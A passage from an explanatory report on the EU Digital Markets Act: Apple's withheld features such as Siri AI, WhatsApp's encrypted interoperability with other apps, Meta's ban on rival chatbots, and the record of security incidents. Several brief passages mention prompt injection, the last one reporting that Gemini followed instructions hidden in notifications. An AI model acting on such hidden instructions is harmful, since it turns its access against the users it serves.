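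On 8 July 2026 the court dismissed Apple's older challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper. Apple had also argued in that case that Article 6(7) interfered disproportionately with its property. The judges held that the article only sets out what a gatekeeper must do once the Commission has designated it, so Apple could not challenge it in a case about designation. They have therefore not decided whether the duty is lawful, and FSFE notes that Apple can still appeal.

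The older case took 32 months, from November 2023 to July 2026. If Google's challenge to the Android order took as long, the court would rule in about May 2029, nine months after the order's last deadline. The judgments on Apple's two pending cases will probably come sooner and may settle some of the questions Google has raised.

### What Apple has held back

Apple has responded to the DMA partly by withholding features from the EU. It left its AI features off European iPhones in October 2024 and released them there in April 2025 (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). At a 2025 DMA workshop, its legal vice president announced further delays (TechRepublic, *Apple*). That September, Apple published a longer list of delays, which Fortune (2025) reported and MacTech (2025) reprinted.

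| Feature | Apple's reason for withholding it | Status in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Uncertainty about the DMA | Arrived April 2025 |
| iPhone Mirroring, which lets a Mac control the phone | No secure way found to offer it on other makers' computers | Still missing in September 2025 |
| Live Translation through AirPods | Conversations had to stay private with other makers' earbuds | Arrived December 2025 |
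| Visited Places and Preferred Routes in Maps | Sharing them would expose users' locations | Still missing in September 2025 |
| Tap to Share, for exchanging details with shops | None reported | Missing when Apple announced it in June 2026 |
| Siri AI on iPhone, iPad and Apple Watch | Rival assistants would get access without enough protection | No launch date as of October 2026 |
| HomeView, a smart-home hub | It depends on Siri AI | Not on sale as of October 2026 |

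The last three entries come from MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026) and its later reports.

Siri AI, which Apple announced on 8 June 2026, matters most here because it is Apple's equivalent of Gemini. Apple says in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that once it launched Siri AI in the EU, it would have to let any assistant read and send messages, make purchases and act in any app, without the protections users need. The Commission refused Apple's proposal to route rival assistants through its Trusted System Agent, the intermediary described earlier, and to phase this in over 18 months while Siri AI was already available.

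Regnier called this a request for an exemption. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports his argument that for 18 months no other assistant would have had an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users. He also said that Apple had been unable to build a solution that met the EU's own privacy and security standards, according to Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

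Apple and the Commission are describing the same offer. Apple would have released its assistant while rivals' assistants were still catching up, and Scott Morton fears that even a short head start could tip the market. But Apple would have needed some time to build a safe gateway, and the Commission gave Google more than a year to open Android. It could have offered Apple a similar period, though Gemini was already on European phones when Google got its period, and Siri AI was not.

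### Is withholding a bargaining tactic?

Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, suspects that Apple is holding Siri AI back partly so that annoyed customers will put pressure on the Commission. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) stresses that Apple has not confirmed this. *Siri AI (nicht) in Europa* (Nicolas, 2026) reports the same suspicion among critics and points to the unusually sharp wording of Apple's press release. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the delay was an effort "to be punitive" (Gadget Hacks).

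Apple did launch Siri AI on Macs in the EU. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS but not macOS, so Apple has no duty to give rivals the same access on Macs. This supports Apple's explanation that it objects to the duty, not to releasing Siri AI in Europe. But a company bargaining to weaken the duty would also withhold the product only where the duty applied.

The earlier delays are a little more informative. Live Translation arrived about three months after Apple said it needed more engineering, as one would expect if that was true. Apple Intelligence arrived after six months, although the law had not changed. If Apple was withholding these features to force a concession, it released them without getting one.

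Siri AI may be different, because Apple has much more to lose by opening it. The delay also costs Apple money, since it cannot sell a $299 hub in 27 countries. Apple could have accepted that cost because of a real security worry or because it wanted a weaker law, and it may well have had both reasons.

The two sides are still talking. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a call on 30 June between Apple's chief executive and Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology. In October Apple again described the talks as constructive but gave no date. Gurman's best case was a further delay of about five months, to March 2027.

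Meanwhile, Rui doesn't have Siri AI on his iPhone. He can't get a rival with equivalent access either, because rivals are entitled only to the access that Apple's own services use. This protects him from the flaws of a powerful assistant on his phone, but it also prevents him from choosing to use one.

### Messaging between WhatsApp and other apps

The DMA treats messaging separately, in Article 7, which requires horizontal interoperability. A gatekeeper's messaging service must exchange messages, free of charge, with a smaller service that asks for it. The duty began with text, images and files sent between two people. Group chats followed two years after designation, and calls are due four years after designation, in September 2027. The duty covers Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. It does not cover Apple's iMessage, because the Commission investigated the service but never designated it.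 The Court of Justice of the European Union confirms that none of the DMA's obligations applies to iMessage.

WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, which means that only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys to read them. Article 7 requires the gatekeeper to preserve that level of security when messages cross between services. Meta's engineers published their design in March 2024. Suppose Marta's employer uses BirdyChat, a small messaging app, and she wants to write to Rui on WhatsApp:

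1. BirdyChat gives Marta's app a signed token that proves who she is, and the app presents it when it connects to WhatsApp's servers.
2. Her app fetches Rui's public key, which anyone may use to encrypt a message that only his phone can decrypt.
3. It encrypts her message with the Signal protocol, the open encryption method that WhatsApp already uses. Another method is acceptable if the smaller service can show that it is equally secure.
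4. WhatsApp's servers pass the encrypted message to Rui's phone, which decrypts it.
5. If she attaches a photo, BirdyChat stores the encrypted file and Rui's phone downloads it through a relay that Meta runs.

Neither company can read the message in transit. But Meta normally controls the app at both ends of a chat, and here it controls only one, so it cannot promise that BirdyChat's app won't store Rui's replies in an unprotected backup or pass them to an AI model after decrypting them. Both companies also learn that Marta and Rui are in contact and when they write.

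Interoperability also weakens defences against spam. A small service can make development easier by connecting its users to WhatsApp through its own server, but Meta then loses technical signals about each device that it uses to spot mass senders. Someone blocked on WhatsApp might also be able to contact the person who blocked them from another app, under a different identifier.

WhatsApp users in Europe have to opt in to these chats, which protects people who never asked for them but leaves users of smaller services with few people to reach. If 5% of WhatsApp users opted in, someone on BirdyChat with 100 friends on WhatsApp could write to about five of them, so she would probably install WhatsApp as well.

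In November 2025, some 20 months after the duty took effect, Meta announced the first two services to join, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal and Threema, which are far better known for privacy, had said in 2024 that they would not connect because they were unwilling to accept weaker protection for their users' data. Meta did not say at the launch how many people it expected to use the connection, but with two little-known partners and an opt-in, the number was almost certainly tiny compared with WhatsApp's hundreds of millions of European users.

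Opening WhatsApp in this way has therefore done little for competition, but the design is a useful precedent for security. The interface carries only encrypted messages and files, so a careless partner can leak chats involving its own users but nothing else on Rui's phone. An assistant with screen automation has no comparable limit. The law can require a narrow interface for messaging because people agree on what sending a message involves, whereas an assistant's tasks vary too much to fit on a single list.

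### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Many more people had used WhatsApp to talk to a rival company's AI assistant. AI companies used WhatsApp's separate interface for businesses to offer their assistants as contacts that anyone could message, and OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT that way. In October 2025 Meta changed the interface's terms to exclude companies whose main product there was a general-purpose assistant. An airline could keep its customer-service bot, but ChatGPT had to leave by 15 January 2026.

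Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to that case in November 2025 and, in December, ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy while it completed the investigation, which was due to end by the close of 2026. The Commission opened a separate case for the rest of the European Economic Area on 4 December 2025 and told Meta in February 2026 that it intended to intervene.

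The fee that Meta then proposed would have made a free assistant more expensive to offer on WhatsApp. If Meta charged, hypothetically, 5 cents for every message an assistant sent, a user who received 200 replies a month would cost the provider €10 in fees, about half the price of a typical subscription, before computing costs. Meta would pay no fee for its own assistant. The Commission's June order restored free access instead.

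That order still applied in early December. Meta's ban remains in force in most other countries, so a European start-up such as Twin can keep its customers at home but has little room to grow abroad through WhatsApp.

Safety played little part in this dispute, and for good reason. An assistant that Marta messages on WhatsApp receives only what she sends it. It cannot read her other chats or press buttons in her bank's app, so a hidden instruction in a document she forwards could distort its answer but do little else unless she had connected the assistant to other services. Free access to WhatsApp's interface therefore adds much less risk than free access to a phone's operating system.

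### Has a forced interface led to a security incident?

Apple has more reason than almost anyone to publicise an attack through an interface that the DMA forced open. In its statement on Siri AI, Apple warns that security researchers have hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos, but it names no case in which the attacker used such an interface. Its complaint about notifications and Wi-Fi histories concerns data that companies requested, not data they misused. Apple also complained about Hot Tub, a pornography app that reached European iPhones through an alternative app store in February 2025, but it objected to the app's content.

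Company statements and news reports are weak evidence that there have been no incidents. A confident answer would need a systematic search of breach notifications, security bulletins and court records in several languages, and even that could miss many incidents.

Victims cannot tell how an attacker got in. If a dishonest watchmaker copied a login code from Rui's notifications and emptied his account, his bank would see a correct code, and the police would probably suspect a SIM swap or a fraudulent phone call. The GDPR requires companies to report many data breaches to the authorities, but the authorities do not normally publish the reports. Companies also do not have to record whether the data passed through an interface that the DMA opened.

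The interfaces are also new. Apple did not have to give all iPhone users the notification feature until June 2026, and three of the nine features are not due until the end of the year. WhatsApp's connections have few users, and no rival assistant yet has the access that Google must provide by August 2027.

Some arithmetic shows how little a clean record would prove. If nobody among *N* users suffers an attack, statisticians can be 95% confident that the true risk per user was below about 3/*N*. If only a share *d* of attacks would ever come to light and be traced to the interface, the limit rises to

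3 / (*N* × *d*).

Suppose 100,000 people had used an interface for six months with no reported attack, and that one attack in ten would be traced. The risk could still be as high as

3 / (100,000 × 0.1) = 0.0003

in six months, or 0.06% a year. If 100 million people later used the interface, that would allow up to 60,000 victims a year. A clean record with these numbers would rule out a disaster on the scale of Apple's warnings, in which most users lost their data, but not a steady trade in stolen accounts.

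The danger from a hijacked assistant is even harder to estimate from this record. A watch that receives Rui's notifications can leak them, but it does not follow instructions hidden in them. SafeBreach reported that Gemini did follow such instructions, using access that Google had given its own product without any mandate.
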